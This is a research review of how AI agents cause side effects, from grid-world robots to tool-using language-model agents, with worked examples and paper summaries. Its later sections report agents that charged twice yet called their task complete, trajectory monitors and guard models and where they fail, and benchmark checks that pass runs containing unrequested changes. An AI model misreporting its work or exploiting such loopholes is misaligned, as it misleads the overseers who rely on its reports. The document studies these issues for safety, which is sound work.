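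The experiment is weaker evidence about history than it might seem. The surfaces in these grids don't move, so position and pushing together determine the penalty. The robot's state includes its coordinates, so the side effect is still Markovian for the planner. The contradictions arise in the model that learns the penalties, which omits the coordinates even in its full version. Omitting them makes sense because a model based on coordinates learns about one cell at a time and has to start again in the next house. But a single grid has only 450 combinations of position and pushing, so learning them one by one would have been feasible.

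Now suppose the robot works in many houses, so its coordinates don't show whether it is on rug or floor. Memory then helps only if the robot's past observations indicate the surface. If its wheels slip on 30% of moves over rug and 10% of moves over floor, and it starts with even odds of being on either, one slip raises the probability of rug to 75%. A second slip on the same surface raises it to 90%. By then the box has dirtied some of the rug, so the robot can use its memory only to protect the rest. If the wheels slip equally often on both surfaces, the probability stays at 50%.

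Planning researchers call this kind of problem a partially observable MDP, because the agent receives only clues about the true state. They used finite-state controllers for such problems before Srivastava and colleagues used them to predict side effects. In that earlier use, the controller's node summarises the agent's past actions and observations, and the agent uses it to choose its next action.

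When no clue is available, the agent can still use the expected penalty. Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest this for a state that corresponds to several real situations of different severity. The agent averages the penalties for those situations, weighted by how likely each situation is. This average suits pedestrians who come and go at random. For a rug that stays in one place, it is correct across many houses but too high or too low in each one.

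### How much memory a rule needs

The memory needed for accumulation can be calculated exactly. Two histories can share a memory value only if every possible continuation would lead to the same verdict for both. The counts in this table were calculated for this report from the rules as stated and are not results from the papers.

| Rule | What the agent has to remember | Values needed |
|---|---|---|
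| At least k splashes | The number of splashes, up to k | k + 1 |
| Steps in Low and colleagues' dirty zone | The number of steps, up to 4 | 5 |
| Consecutive hot steps in their server room | The current hot streak and the worst category so far | 7 |
| Share of n rug cells dirtied | Which cells are dirty | Up to 2ⁿ |
| Fast through puddles for more than 25% of a route of up to H steps | 4 × (fast steps) − (all steps) | Up to 4H + 1 |

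The splash rule needs every count from 0 to k − 1, plus one value for "k or more", and none of these can be merged. If the limit is five, for example, two more splashes bring a trip with three splashes to the limit but leave a trip with two below it. With k = 2, this gives the three nodes that were enough for the two puddles.

The robot has to track much more information for the rug. Pushing the box over a cell that is already dirty adds nothing to the dirty area, but a plain count would include that cell twice, so the robot has to know which cells it has already dirtied. A rug of 20 cells has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible patterns of dirt. The 25% limit reduces this a lot, because once six cells are dirty the verdict is "severe" whatever happens next. The robot therefore needs only the patterns with up to five dirty cells, plus one value for "more than five". That makes 21,701 values,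 or fewer if the robot's moves can't produce all of the patterns.

If the robot never crosses the same cell twice, a count from zero to five plus a value for "more than five" is enough, so it needs seven values instead of 21,701. Efficient routes rarely cross a cell twice, which may be why the eight-node controller for box pushing could label about 91% of test trajectories correctly.

The puddle rule can be tracked with one number instead of separate counts of fast steps through puddles and of all steps. If f of the t steps so far were fast steps through puddles, the share f/t is above a quarter exactly when 4f − t is above zero. Each fast puddle step adds 3 to this counter and every other step subtracts 1. A trip with 3 such steps out of 10 ends at 2, which is over the limit, and with three more dry cells it ends at −1, which is under it. On routes of up to H steps, the counter lies between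 −H and 3H, so it has at most 4H + 1 values, or 113 for 28 steps. Srivastava and colleagues' full rule needs one more value, to record that the car has driven fast past a pedestrian.

No finite controller can apply the puddle rule to routes of every length. If a controller has N nodes, trips can begin with 1, 2, and so on up to N + 1 fast steps through puddles. There are more beginnings than nodes, so two of them, with i and j steps where i is smaller than j, must leave the controller at the same node. If both trips then continue with 3i ordinary steps and end, the share of fast steps is exactly 25% on the first, which is acceptable, and j/(j + 3i) on the second, which is more than 25%. The controller receives the same observations on both trips after reaching that node, so it gives them the same label, and one label is wrong. Random moves between nodes, which the learned controllers use,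 don't remove this limit if the controller must label every trip correctly with a probability of, say, 90%.

A seven-node controller can therefore only approximate the rule, because it can't track the count exactly even on a 28-step trip. It was still about 89% accurate, probably because few test trips ended close to the limit. A planner that tried to use the whole 25% allowance would look for trips that end close to the limit, where a small controller is least reliable. In the published tests, the tolerance for mild side effects was mostly zero, so the planner had no reason to choose such trips.

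In principle, one of the numbers in Low and colleagues' recurrent network could serve as the counter, which is an advantage for rules about shares and averages.

### What the theorems assume about the state

Several theorems show that no Markov reward can express certain tasks. Nearly all of them assume a fixed definition of the state, so they don't establish limits on rewards in general.

Abel and colleagues give the example of an agent on a grid that may choose any direction but must always move in that direction. The state is its position (x, y). As with the user who wants the car to drive fast at exactly one puddle, no Markov reward on this state makes the acceptable policies, and no others, optimal. Adding the direction of the last move to the state solves the problem, because the reward can then penalise a change of direction. The added variable has five values, one for each direction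 and one for "hasn't moved yet".

Another of their examples closely matches the two puddles. Suppose a user accepts any combination of speeds except fast at both. No Markov reward makes exactly the three acceptable policies optimal, but one can make all three score higher than the bad one. If driving fast earns a reward of −1 at each puddle, the four policies score 0, −1, −1 and −2. A planner that maximises this reward will drive slowly past both puddles and lose the minute it could have saved, because the reward doesn't convey that the user would also accept driving fast past one of them.

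These failures also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no Markov reward could express some of the sets, and the share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Because the sets were random, the results don't show how often a Markov reward would fail to express what real users want.

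*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* gives the exact condition for a Markov reward. Preferences must satisfy the usual axioms of rational choice, and an earlier event may only scale the difference in value between two continuations, by a factor between 0 and 1 that is the same for all continuations. The preferences of a user who tolerates one splash violate this condition. At the start of the trip, the difference between "splash" and "no splash" is zero. After a first splash, it is the full penalty, and multiplying zero by any factor cannot produce a penalty. The paper also notes that Abel and colleagues' results concern rewards that are Markov "with respect to the same state space", and that a later construction of new states resolves the counterexample in which each action must be used exactly once.

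Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate's *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* also keeps the states, transitions and discount factor fixed. It proves that a single Markov reward can reproduce a multi-objective agent's ranking of policies only if a weighted sum of the objectives gives the same ranking. Apart from degenerate cases, a single Markov reward on the same states therefore can't replace a strict ranking of task over side effects, or a constrained MDP in which one objective must reach a threshold.

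Another theorem concerns attitudes to risk. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, their totals differ only by rescaling and shifting. So if one reward counts splashes, no other Markov reward can make the penalty grow with the square of that total.

Skalse and Abate note an exception: in an environment shaped like a tree, the total reward can be transformed in any way. Each state in a tree can be reached by only one path, so it already contains the whole history. They don't regard this as a solution, because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment to write the reward, and the same reward would no longer produce the same behaviour in a different environment.

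Their last theorem covers instructions such as "always be able to return to the start", which concern what the agent could do, regardless of what it does. They count existing work on avoiding side effects, including relative reachability, among these cases. Some Markov reward expresses such an instruction in any one known environment, but no single reward expresses it in every environment unless the instruction is trivial. Recording more of the past doesn't help, because the missing information is about how the environment works.

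Using several rewards at once relaxes some of these limits without changing the state. According to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), any set of deterministic policies can be characterised by some collection of Markov rewards. If a user wants the car to drive fast at exactly one of two puddles, the designer could require the expected number of fast passes to be at least one and at most one. Among deterministic policies, only the two acceptable ones meet both requirements. But a policy that tosses a fair coin at each puddle also averages one fast pass, even though it drives fast at both puddles on a quarter of trips.

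### What it costs to enlarge the state

The theorems are a good reason to enlarge the state whenever a small memory is enough, as it was for the two puddles. The objections of Srivastava et al. and Low et al. concern the resources that a larger state requires.

One objection to adding history to the state is that a larger state may make the primary task too hard to plan. This is true of the rug with 21,701 values, but the objection applies to any large memory, whether it is in the state or in a controller. A controller with eight nodes multiplies the number of states by eight, just as an eight-valued feature would. The learned controller saves computation because it is approximate. On the driving grid, which has 450 combinations of position and speed, a seven-node controller gives 3,150 joint states, while an exact counter for 28-step trips would give about 51,000.

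Low and colleagues also warn that an expanded state may introduce new risks and require extensive data collection and evaluation. A separate controller avoids only part of this work, because the agent's new policy needs testing either way.

The most serious objection to relying on a hand-made state is that somebody has to know which features matter. This applies almost as strongly to the learned controllers of Srivastava and colleagues, which depend on a labelling function that the designer supplies.

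Low and colleagues come closer to avoiding the problem, because their network reads the states and actions directly. In the dirty-zone test, it learned the zone's location from the robot's coordinates. In the server-room test, it had the room temperatures, which the heating task needed anyway. Both tests therefore supply the relevant feature in some form. If the dirty zone changed location every run and the robot couldn't sense it, the labels would contradict each other, as they did in the experiment without surface types, and training on 200,000 examples would only give a more precise estimate of their average.

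A designer who doesn't know which features will matter can still give the agent more sensors than its task requires and use a program to identify which ones predict the complaints. This requires more data, because every irrelevant feature is another possible explanation for a complaint that the program has to rule out. Alternatively, the designer can leave the judgement to someone who can see the room. When a person rolls up the rug after watching a few runs, Saisubramanian and colleagues' method requires the person to notice the dirt but places no requirements on the agent's state.

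## What can people teach an agent about its side effects?

A person who rolls up a rug knows that dirt on it is bad, but the robot doesn't. Every way of avoiding side effects needs this kind of knowledge, and researchers disagree about where to get it. Penalties for change are meant to replace it with a general measure, such as lost options. Designers can also supply it in advance by writing rules. Users can supply it once the agent is at work by judging single actions or whole trips, saying which things may change, or rearranging the room.

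### Feedback on single actions

In 2022, Saisubramanian and colleagues compared several kinds of feedback for learning the penalty for each action in each state. An oracle that makes no mistakes gave the feedback in place of a person.

| Feedback | What the person does | What the agent infers | Main bias or difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random queries | Gives the exact penalty for an action and state picked at random | That penalty | People rarely know exact penalties |
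| Strict approval | Rejects every harmful action in a random sample | A fixed penalty for each rejected action | Mild and severe harm look the same |
| Lenient approval | Rejects only severely harmful actions in a random sample | A fixed penalty for each rejected action | Mild harm looks harmless |
| Corrections | Watches a run, stops the agent before a bad action and names a better one | Every other action in that state is harmful | Many harmless actions look harmful |
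| Demonstrations | Performs the whole task | The agent's own action is harmful wherever it differs | Nothing about states outside the demonstrations |
| Exploration | Nothing, once a designer has put penalties into a simulator | The penalty it receives | Mostly covers states near the usual route |

The fixed penalty was the largest one in the problem, 10 in these tests.

When the side effects were avoidable, random queries and strict approval reduced them considerably with 500 answers. In box pushing, the agent predicted penalties from two features that have only six combinations, so 500 answers average about 83 per combination. The largest budget, 7,000 queries, is about 31 for every cell of a 15-by-15 grid, far more than anyone would answer about a room in their home.

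Learning from corrections took few samples, since each correction labels all the actions in a state. But someone has to watch the robot constantly, and many of the labels are wrong. For example, if the robot is about to push the box onto the rug and the person tells it to go left, the robot also labels going right as harmful, even though going right may be safe.

Demonstrations were less reliable, and adding more didn't always help. They contain few examples of harm, and a person may demonstrate a detour that the agent's slack doesn't allow. The agent also treats harmless differences between the person's choices and its own as evidence of harm. If the person walks to the left of a table and a robot would have gone to the right, the robot learns to avoid the right. Even so, demonstrations were better than no feedback.

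Lenient approval did worse than strict approval on avoidable side effects because the agent never learned about the mild ones. Strict approval had trouble when side effects were unavoidable. For example, suppose one route crosses four cells with a penalty of 5 each and another crosses three cells with a penalty of 10 each. The true totals are 20 and 30. An agent trained with strict approval assigns 10 to every harmful cell, so it calculates 40 and 30 and takes the worse route. An agent trained with lenient approval calculates 0 and 30 and takes the better one. Demonstrations did as well as the other kinds of feedback when harm was unavoidable.

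The exploring agents took a random action on 10%, 50% or 90% of their steps, and all three performed about equally well. They learned little about distant parts of the grid, but agents often need that knowledge only around their usual route. When side effects were unavoidable, they performed as well as the agent that received exact penalties. Exploration saves the user effort, but a designer still has to program the penalties into the simulator, and a designer who overlooked the rug when writing the objective would leave it out of the simulator too. A robot could explore a real living room instead, but it would dirty the rug while learning about it.

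### Labels on whole trips

None of this feedback can express that a side effect happens too often, because it attaches each penalty to a single action. Suppose the car asks at each puddle whether it may drive fast, and the user tolerates two splashes per trip but not three. A user who keeps the earlier splashes in mind will say yes twice and then no, but the car records all three answers for the same action and the same features. If "no" carries a penalty of 10, the car learns an average penalty of about 3.3 per splash, while the user's answers imply 0 for each of the first two and 10 for the third.

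The question could include the count, as in "May I drive fast here after two splashes?", but only if somebody has already realised that the count matters.

A label on a finished trip avoids this problem, but it doesn't identify the step at fault. If the person can replay a bad trip of 30 steps and say whether it was still acceptable at a given point, five answers are enough to find the step where it became unacceptable, because each answer halves the possibilities and five halvings can distinguish up to 32 steps. This works only if a trip can't become acceptable again after becoming unacceptable. When the third splash makes a trip unacceptable, the search identifies only that splash, even though it is no more to blame than the first two.

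Srivastava and colleagues' controller learned box pushing from 75 labelled trajectories, a number that can't be compared directly with 500 queries because each trajectory contains many moves. A trip between opposite corners of a 15-by-15 grid takes at least 28 moves, so 75 such trips contain at least 2,100. The robot has to make all of these moves, in reality or in a simulator, whereas it can ask about an action without taking it. The effort per label also depends on the harm. A person can tell whether a rug got dirty by looking once at the end of the trip, because the dirt stays. To judge what share of a car's route it drove fast through puddles, they have to watch the whole trip or check a recording.

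The programs also had to learn different things. An agent used the 500 answers to learn a penalty for a few combinations of features, and the researchers measured the penalties it then incurred. A controller used the 75 labels to learn to sort trips, with help from a labelling function that already reported the relevant events, and the researchers measured how often it sorted them correctly. A fair comparison would test both methods on the same features and the same harm, and count the minutes of a person's time each one used.

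Collecting examples of bad trips in the real world can also be slow and do damage. Srivastava and colleagues based their training runs on a policy that nearly always dirtied the rug. Collecting 75 such runs in a real house at one a day would take two and a half months, and the rug would need repeated cleaning. The nearly 200,000 trajectories that Low and colleagues used for each task could only come from a simulator. A simulator avoids the damage, and a person can notice a problem in it that its designers overlooked, but only if it shows the thing at risk, such as the rug.

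### Asking which things may change

An agent that asks before it acts doesn't need examples of harm. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), Zhang, Durfee and Singh divide the features of the world into three groups. The agent may change "free" features, such as its own location, and must never change "locked" ones, such as a priceless vase. The rest are "unknown", and the agent treats them as locked until the user gives permission.

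The planner uses a linear program much like the one for controllers. If x(s,a) is the frequency of action a in state s, the added constraint is

x(s,a) = 0

for every state s in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value. The constraint covers the whole trip, so opening a locked door is forbidden even if the agent closes it again afterwards.

Asking about every unknown feature would exhaust the user, so the agent first works out which ones could affect its plans. In the paper's example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route crosses a carpet. Two others involve moving a box (b1 or b2) and opening door d2, and a longer one goes around the boxes but still uses d2. The robot doesn't need to ask about a third box and another closed door, because no best plan would disturb them, whatever the user permits.

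The algorithm finds the relevant features by planning repeatedly. It first plans with every unknown feature free. This gives the carpet route, so the carpet is relevant. It then locks the carpet and plans again, which gives the route through b1 and d2. It continues this way until no new features appear. The four relevant features have 16 possible combinations of locks, but the algorithm can skip 11 of them because an earlier plan already gives the answer.

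If the agent may ask only one question, about at most k features, it chooses the question with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is the value the agent loses by not asking the best question, and the maximum is over everything the user might permit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot already knows a safe route of 20 moves. The carpet route takes 8 moves, the route that only opens d2 takes 15, and the routes through b1 and b2 take 12 and 13.

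| Question | Worst case | Best the robot can do | With the best question | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | Only d2 may change | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Door d2 | Only the carpet may change | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Carpet and d2 | Only b1 and d2 may change | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| Box b1 and d2 | Only the carpet may change | 20 | 8 | 12 |

The robot asks about the carpet if it can ask about one feature, and about the carpet and the door if it can ask about two. In simulated navigation tasks, Zhang and colleagues' method found such questions faster than a more exhaustive search did, and its questions were better than those from the best heuristic known at the time. However, the criterion ignores probabilities, so the robot would ask about the carpet even in a house where the owner is almost certain to refuse.

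In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) do use probabilities. The agent doesn't know any safe plan at first. It asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists, and it tries to keep the expected number of questions low.

In one example there are two routes, which can be pictured as passing through the same door and then crossing different rugs. The user would allow the door to change with probability 0.5 and each rug with probability 0.6. A natural approach is to pick the route most likely to be safe and ask about its likeliest feature, which is a rug. This takes 2.24 questions on average. Asking about the door first takes only

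1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.4) = 1.7

questions. Half of the time the user refuses and no route is left. Otherwise the robot asks about one rug, and about the other only if the user refuses the first.

The algorithm finds such questions by keeping two lists of feature sets. The first list contains the features that each route would change, here {door, rug 1} and {door, rug 2}. If every set on this list contains a locked feature, there is no safe plan. The second list contains the smallest sets of features that would block every route if locked, here {door} and {rug 1, rug 2}. If every set on this list contains a free feature, a safe plan exists. A good question makes progress on both lists, so the agent does well to ask about the door, which appears in three of the four sets. In the paper's tests, this method asked close to the optimal number of questions and needed much less computation than finding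 the optimum.

This caution requires the agent to know a lot before it asks anything. It must already know that crossing the carpet makes the carpet dirty, and the only thing it doesn't know is whether the user minds. The box robot in the 2022 article knows neither, and a robot with no feature for dirt would never ask about it.

Permission to change a feature also doesn't limit how often the robot may change it. The user can lock the rug completely or let the robot dirty all of it. If the state includes a feature for "more than a quarter of the rug is dirty", the user could lock that feature and still allow the first patches. The method can therefore handle harm from a whole trip if somebody has added a feature that tracks it. If the state has no splash counter, a pedestrian who is splashed and then dries off leaves no changed feature to ask the user about.

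### Choosing how to ask

Since each kind of feedback has a different bias, an agent could combine several. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), the agent chooses both where to ask and in what format. The seven formats are approval, corrections, versions of both in which the person also states the severity, a choice between two actions, demonstrations, and the direction of the person's gaze. The agent knows in advance the cost C(f) of each format f and the probability ψ(f) that the person will respond to it.

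At each round, the agent works as follows:

1. It groups similar states into clusters, for example grass with puddles, grass without puddles, and concrete.
2. It picks a batch of states, taking more from clusters where the latest feedback differed most from its earlier predictions. It measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
3. It picks a format for the whole batch and asks the person.
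4. It retrains its model of side effects on all the answers so far.

To pick the format, it maximises

ψ(f) / (V_f C(f)) + √( log t / (n_f + ε) )

where t is the number of the round, n_f is how often the person has answered in format f, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The square root favours formats that the agent has rarely used. V_f is the divergence between the feedback and the retrained model, averaged over the batch. The paper calls V_f an information gain and describes the agent as maximising it, yet the formula divides by it. The formula makes more sense if V_f is read as the error that remains after learning, because the agent then favours formats it learns well from.

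In four simulated tasks, this method's side-effect penalties were similar to or lower than those of the alternatives, which included always using the lowest-cost format and always using the one the person was most likely to answer. Avoiding harm slowed the agent down. In an outdoor navigation task where damage to grass was unavoidable, its average trip cost was 49.2, compared with 36.1 for an agent that ignored side effects. An agent that knew all the penalties had a cost of 51.4, so most of the increase seems to come from avoiding the harm rather than from mistakes in learning about it. But the method adds the penalty to the task cost with equal weight, so it has no slack setting to limit how much longer a trip can become.

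Corrections were again the most efficient format when used alone. Combining formats often helped, but the best order varied. Demonstrations worked better before corrections when a robot had to push a box past hazards, and after corrections when it had to avoid vases. A designer would have trouble predicting the best order, which is a good reason to let the agent choose.

The feedback was simulated, and Anand and Saisubramanian assume that people answer immediately and correctly. Even correct answers can produce wrong labels in some formats. When the agent offers two safe actions, the person picks one at random and the agent marks the other as harmful. The agent converts feedback in all seven formats into labels for single actions in single states, so choosing a better format doesn't help a user who objects to the number of splashes.

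### Rearranging the surroundings

A person can use what they know without teaching the agent anything, for example by rolling up the rug after watching a few sample trips. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, call this environment shaping, and call the person who makes the changes, usually the user, the designer. The designer picks the change with the largest benefit net of its cost, assuming the agent's policy will stay the same. The agent then plans again, which may show that the assumption was wrong. The designer tries other changes, always starting from the original layout, until the penalty is tolerable, no changes are left, or none is worth its cost. The designer then keeps the best layout found.

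If many changes are similar, the designer can save time by testing only a few different ones.

The designer judges the policy as a whole and doesn't have to divide the penalty among actions. Suppose the designer doesn't mind dirt on up to 25% of a 20-cell rug but assigns a penalty of 30 to anything more. The robot's route crosses six cells, or 30%. Sliding the rug so that the route crosses only five would remove the penalty. If that takes 1 unit of effort, the net benefit is 30 − 1 = 29. Covering all 20 cells with a protective sheet would also remove the penalty, but at 0.2 per cell the net benefit is 30 − 4 = 26, so the designer slides the rug. The robot's model doesn't include the rug, and the robot makes the same moves as before, without a splash counter, a controller or a learned penalty.

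Changes like this one are "policy-preserving", because they affect only features that the agent's planning ignores. The agent loses no time on its task, and nobody has to test a new policy. Blocking off part of the room is different, since the robot may then need a longer route.

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein prove that in the final layout the agent can still do its task within the slack, and that its side effects are no worse than at the start. The side effects may still be intolerable, because every possible change might be too weak or too expensive. The proof also assumes that the designer knows the agent's exact policy. A designer who sees only sample trips can easily miss rare harm. If 5% of trips go badly, there is a 77% chance that five samples include none of them, although a designer who understands the policy might still foresee the problem.

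In a simulated box-pushing task with 24 possible changes, at most five sample trajectories were enough to choose a change that removed all the side effects, including those the robot couldn't have avoided by itself. Testing only three different changes worked about as well as considering all 24. In a driving task with potholes, considering every change eliminated the side effects after ten sample trajectories, while considering at most four reduced but did not eliminate them.

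Learning from 500 pieces of feedback did much worse than shaping in these tests, but the setup favoured shaping. The box-pushing robot had no slack and no information about the surface under it, so it could hardly have learned to avoid the rug. The tests therefore show that shaping works when an agent can't learn, but not which approach is better when it can.

Shaping becomes more attractive when many agents share the same surroundings. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein simulated between 10 and 300 cars, with the road authority as the designer. Filling a pothole cost 2 units, and each car that drove fast through a deep one incurred a penalty of 5, so on a busy road a single repair could prevent penalties many times greater than its cost. Giving feedback to each car separately sometimes worked just as well when there were few cars, but someone would have had to supervise each one. The authority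 could also lower the speed limit in some areas, which the simulation represented by disabling the cars' fast moves. That is closer to imposing a rule on the cars than to changing their surroundings.

The main weakness is that somebody must be able and willing to make the changes. Saisubramanian and colleagues add that a permanent change may interfere with other agents or with the same agent's later tasks. A rug that the user moves out of the box robot's way may end up in the path of the vacuum cleaner.

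### What users say they would accept

The same 2021 paper reports a survey on whether people would tolerate side effects and help reduce them. The researchers recruited 500 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks, and invited 300 of them, all over 30, to the main surveys. They analysed 180 valid responses about a household robot and 180 about a self-driving car. *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects*, a set of slides by Saisubramanian on the same work, gives the number as 183 for each.

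| Question | Household robot | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Would tolerate the side effect | 77% (water sprayed on a wall) | 88% (bumpy ride over potholes), 57% (hard braking at stop signs) |
| Average tolerance, from 1 to 5 | 3.06 | 3.17 |
| Trust unaffected | 52% | 51% |
| Trust may suffer if the problem continues | 34% | 43% |
| Would help by changing something | 74% (protective sheet) | 93% (pothole sensor) |
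| Would also pay, among those willing to help | 64% ($10) | 62% ($50) |

The last two rows together imply that about 48% of all respondents would buy the sheet and 57% the sensor. The sensor limits the car's speed at potholes, so it changes the car more than the road, and its high figure is weak evidence of willingness to rearrange a street. According to the slides, respondents were also generally willing to give feedback and to accept a slower route, especially in the car.

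The survey asked about imagined machines, its sample left out younger adults, and with 180 responses, a figure such as 77% has a margin of error of about six percentage points. The answers support the assumption that many users would accept mild side effects and take some trouble to reduce them, but they don't show that users can give accurate labels or pick good changes, as the simulations assume. The answers about trust come closest to a preference that depends on history, since between a third and a half of respondents said they might lose trust if the problem continued. The published figures don't show how many jolts or wet walls respondents would accept before losing trust.

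## Does the distinction matter for software agents in use today?

Most of the evidence so far comes from small grids and simulated robots, but many of the agents people now use are language models that use tools to edit files, run commands, send emails and charge cards. Designers could concentrate on blocking single bad actions if those cause nearly all of these agents' side effects, but a check on each step will miss any harm that builds up over steps that are acceptable on their own.

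An instruction to such an agent is an incomplete objective, much like the box robot's cost function. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe two gaps behind this in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and what they wrote down. For example, a manager may realise only after an agent has paid its first large refund that such refunds need a person's approval. The model gap is the difference between the environment that developers assumed and the real one, as when a test replaces an outside service with a stand-in that lacks the service's rate limits.

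### An agent without a written state space

Researchers model tool-using agents with much the same mathematics as they use for robots. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) models the agent's task as a partially observable MDP and uses a safety score to rate the whole trajectory of actions and observations, given the user's instruction. This set-up does not require the harm to be split into a separate penalty for each step.

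The analogy is weaker for the state. The box robot's designers wrote down coordinates and surface types, so anyone could check whether those features determined the harm. Nobody has written such a list for a company's servers, mailboxes and bank accounts. The closest equivalent is the agent's context, the text that the model receives before each choice. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), the context contains the task and all earlier actions and observations. If the context counts as the state, a third splash is a Markovian side effect for such an agent, because the context records the first two.

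The distinction still matters. The transcript contains only what the tools returned, which may leave out what happened afterwards or what another agent did. Long contexts may also lose their oldest parts. And the programs that reward or block an agent often receive much less than the agent does, perhaps a single tool call or the final contents of a database, so they can lack relevant history that the agent has.

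### Duplicated actions

An agent that charges a customer twice makes the same call both times, but only the first charge is right. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how often agents repeat an action when they can't tell whether the first attempt worked. The study ran 25,930 episodes with nine recent models on simulated services for billing, email, social media and similar work. A ledger recorded every effect, including those the agent later undid, so a double charge stayed on record even if the agent refunded it.

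When a request times out, it may never have run, it may have run but its reply was lost, or it may still be in transit and run later. The six strongest models nearly always checked before retrying. They duplicated 0.5% of actions whose reply was lost, but 56% of those still in transit. The network also delivered some requests twice without any error message, and 74% of these produced duplicates.

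Li proves that checking alone can't solve the problem of requests in flight. Suppose an agent checks for ten minutes, finds no charge, and sends the request again. It has to resend eventually, because otherwise the customer never pays if the first request failed. But if the first request is only delayed and runs after 15 minutes, the agent still resends after ten, and the customer pays twice. A better memory wouldn't prevent this, because the agent's observations during those ten minutes are exactly the same in both cases.

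Waiting helps only if somebody knows the longest possible delay. In one test, the delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours. Even a rule that waited up to an hour before trying again finished the task without duplicates in only 84% of episodes, which took about 50 simulated minutes on average.

A better remedy is an idempotency key, a label that the agent attaches to a request. The service records each key it handles, and if the same key arrives again, it returns the original result without repeating the action. In effect, the service keeps the splash counter for the agent. The table gives duplicate rates for four models, first with keys available on only a few actions and then with keys available on all of them.

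| Problem | Keys on a few actions | Keys on every action |
|---|---|---|
| Reply lost | 9% | 4% |
| Misleading server error | 21% | 6% |
| Request still in flight | 61% | 9% |
| Request delivered twice | 74% | 7% |

Most of the remaining duplicates in flight came from agents that hadn't attached a key to their first attempt. The remedy resembles Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's environment shaping, since it changes the service rather than the agent.

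The strongest models produced fewer duplicates when they had no way to check an action's result (13%) than when they had one (about 30%). Without a check, they usually asked a human operator, who could find out what had happened, but they relied on a check if there was one, even when it couldn't show a request still in progress.

The wording of the instruction also mattered. Each task normally ended with a sentence asking for every action to happen exactly once. When Li removed it, the duplication rate for requests in flight rose from 58% to 71%. Most people would leave that sentence out, thinking it too obvious to write.

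These rates apply to episodes in which the researcher injected a fault, so they don't show how often agents charge people twice in practice. Without a fault, the agents produced no duplicates. When an agent produced a duplicate, it still reported the task as completed 90% of the time.

### Sequences of acceptable steps

A duplicate becomes harmful because of one earlier event, whereas *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) studies longer sequences. In its example, an agent reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it to an outsider. A check on each step alone might approve all three, although together they leak data.

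Their monitor keeps a running summary of the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. This gives 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 possible states, which twelve rules sort into five risk levels. The monitor uses recorded runs to estimate the chance that the agent will reach the worst level within the next few steps. It is a hand-written controller, like those for rules about an agent's history, with this forecast added.

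Claude Sonnet generated the runs on 40 simulated office and technical tasks. On 72 test runs, the monitor caught 36 of 38 violations (95%) and raised false alarms on 4 of the 34 safe runs (12%). A language model that judged each step without memory caught 53% of the violations and raised false alarms on 38% of the safe runs.

This result is weaker evidence for memory than it appears, because the type of task could also explain it. All 100 runs on communication tasks ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 on data handling, but only 6 of the other 157 runs did. The monitor has access to the task type. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task before it began would need no record of the agent's steps, yet it would perform about as well as the monitor, catching 97% of the violations with false alarms on 12% of safe runs.

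The labels are also weak. Most come from rules about tools and files that can't detect whether an email contained anything confidential. The summary keeps only the most sensitive kind of data encountered so far, so reading one customer's record has the same effect on it as reading a thousand.

Dhodapkar and Pishori tested whether the current risk level is enough to predict the next one. Predictions from the current level alone were correct 75% of the time, compared with 82% when the model also used the previous level, and a statistical test rejected the Markov assumption. But a monitor that used both levels caught the same share of violations, with the same rate of false alarms, as one that used only the current level.

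It is hard for programs to judge whole trajectories. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety From Within*, note that whether a tool call is safe can depend on the interaction that led to it. They tested guard models on six sets of labelled trajectories, using macro-F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed harm and false alarms. The best openly available guard scored 62.3. A program that read a language model's internal activity scored up to 86.2, but only 65.7 on sets it hadn't trained on, probably because much of what it had learned was specific to its training sets.

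Some trajectory-level research is about intended harm, not side effects. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026), for example, studies harmful goals that someone has split into innocent-looking requests.

For known kinds of harm, a written rule may be more reliable than a learned judge. *Small agents should know what their tools do* calls a run "effect-safe" if the user has confirmed every destructive call, the agent never repeats an action that would take effect twice, and the agent reads the relevant data before every change. A program can check all three conditions by replaying the recorded calls. As worded, though, the second condition would also rule out a necessary retry of a request that never ran.

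*CASEL* (2026) instead adds up expected harm. It multiplies the probability that each proposed call is wrong by the consequence if it is, and a ledger can track the total. The probability may depend on the history, so a repeated charge can count as wrong even though the first one didn't. But the total is still an expected value, so limiting it has the same weakness as limiting the expected number of splashes.

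### What a comparison of final states can detect

Benchmarks often grade an agent by the data it leaves behind rather than the steps it took. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) tested whether two benchmarks detect an unrequested change when the requested work is complete. Abrich edited correct runs by hand to add such a change, then confirmed that it appeared in the stored data before the benchmark's own check graded the run.

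In one task in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, the agent has to send payment requests to three coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. When Abrich repeated the last request in a correct run, one coworker received two, but the run still passed because the check matches requests to coworkers without counting them. Across 48 tasks from 16 templates, six duplicates passed, all from two of the templates. In the other tasks, the check rejected the repeat or the repeat added nothing to the stored data. Adding a count to the faulty checks made them reject all six duplicates without rejecting the correct runs.

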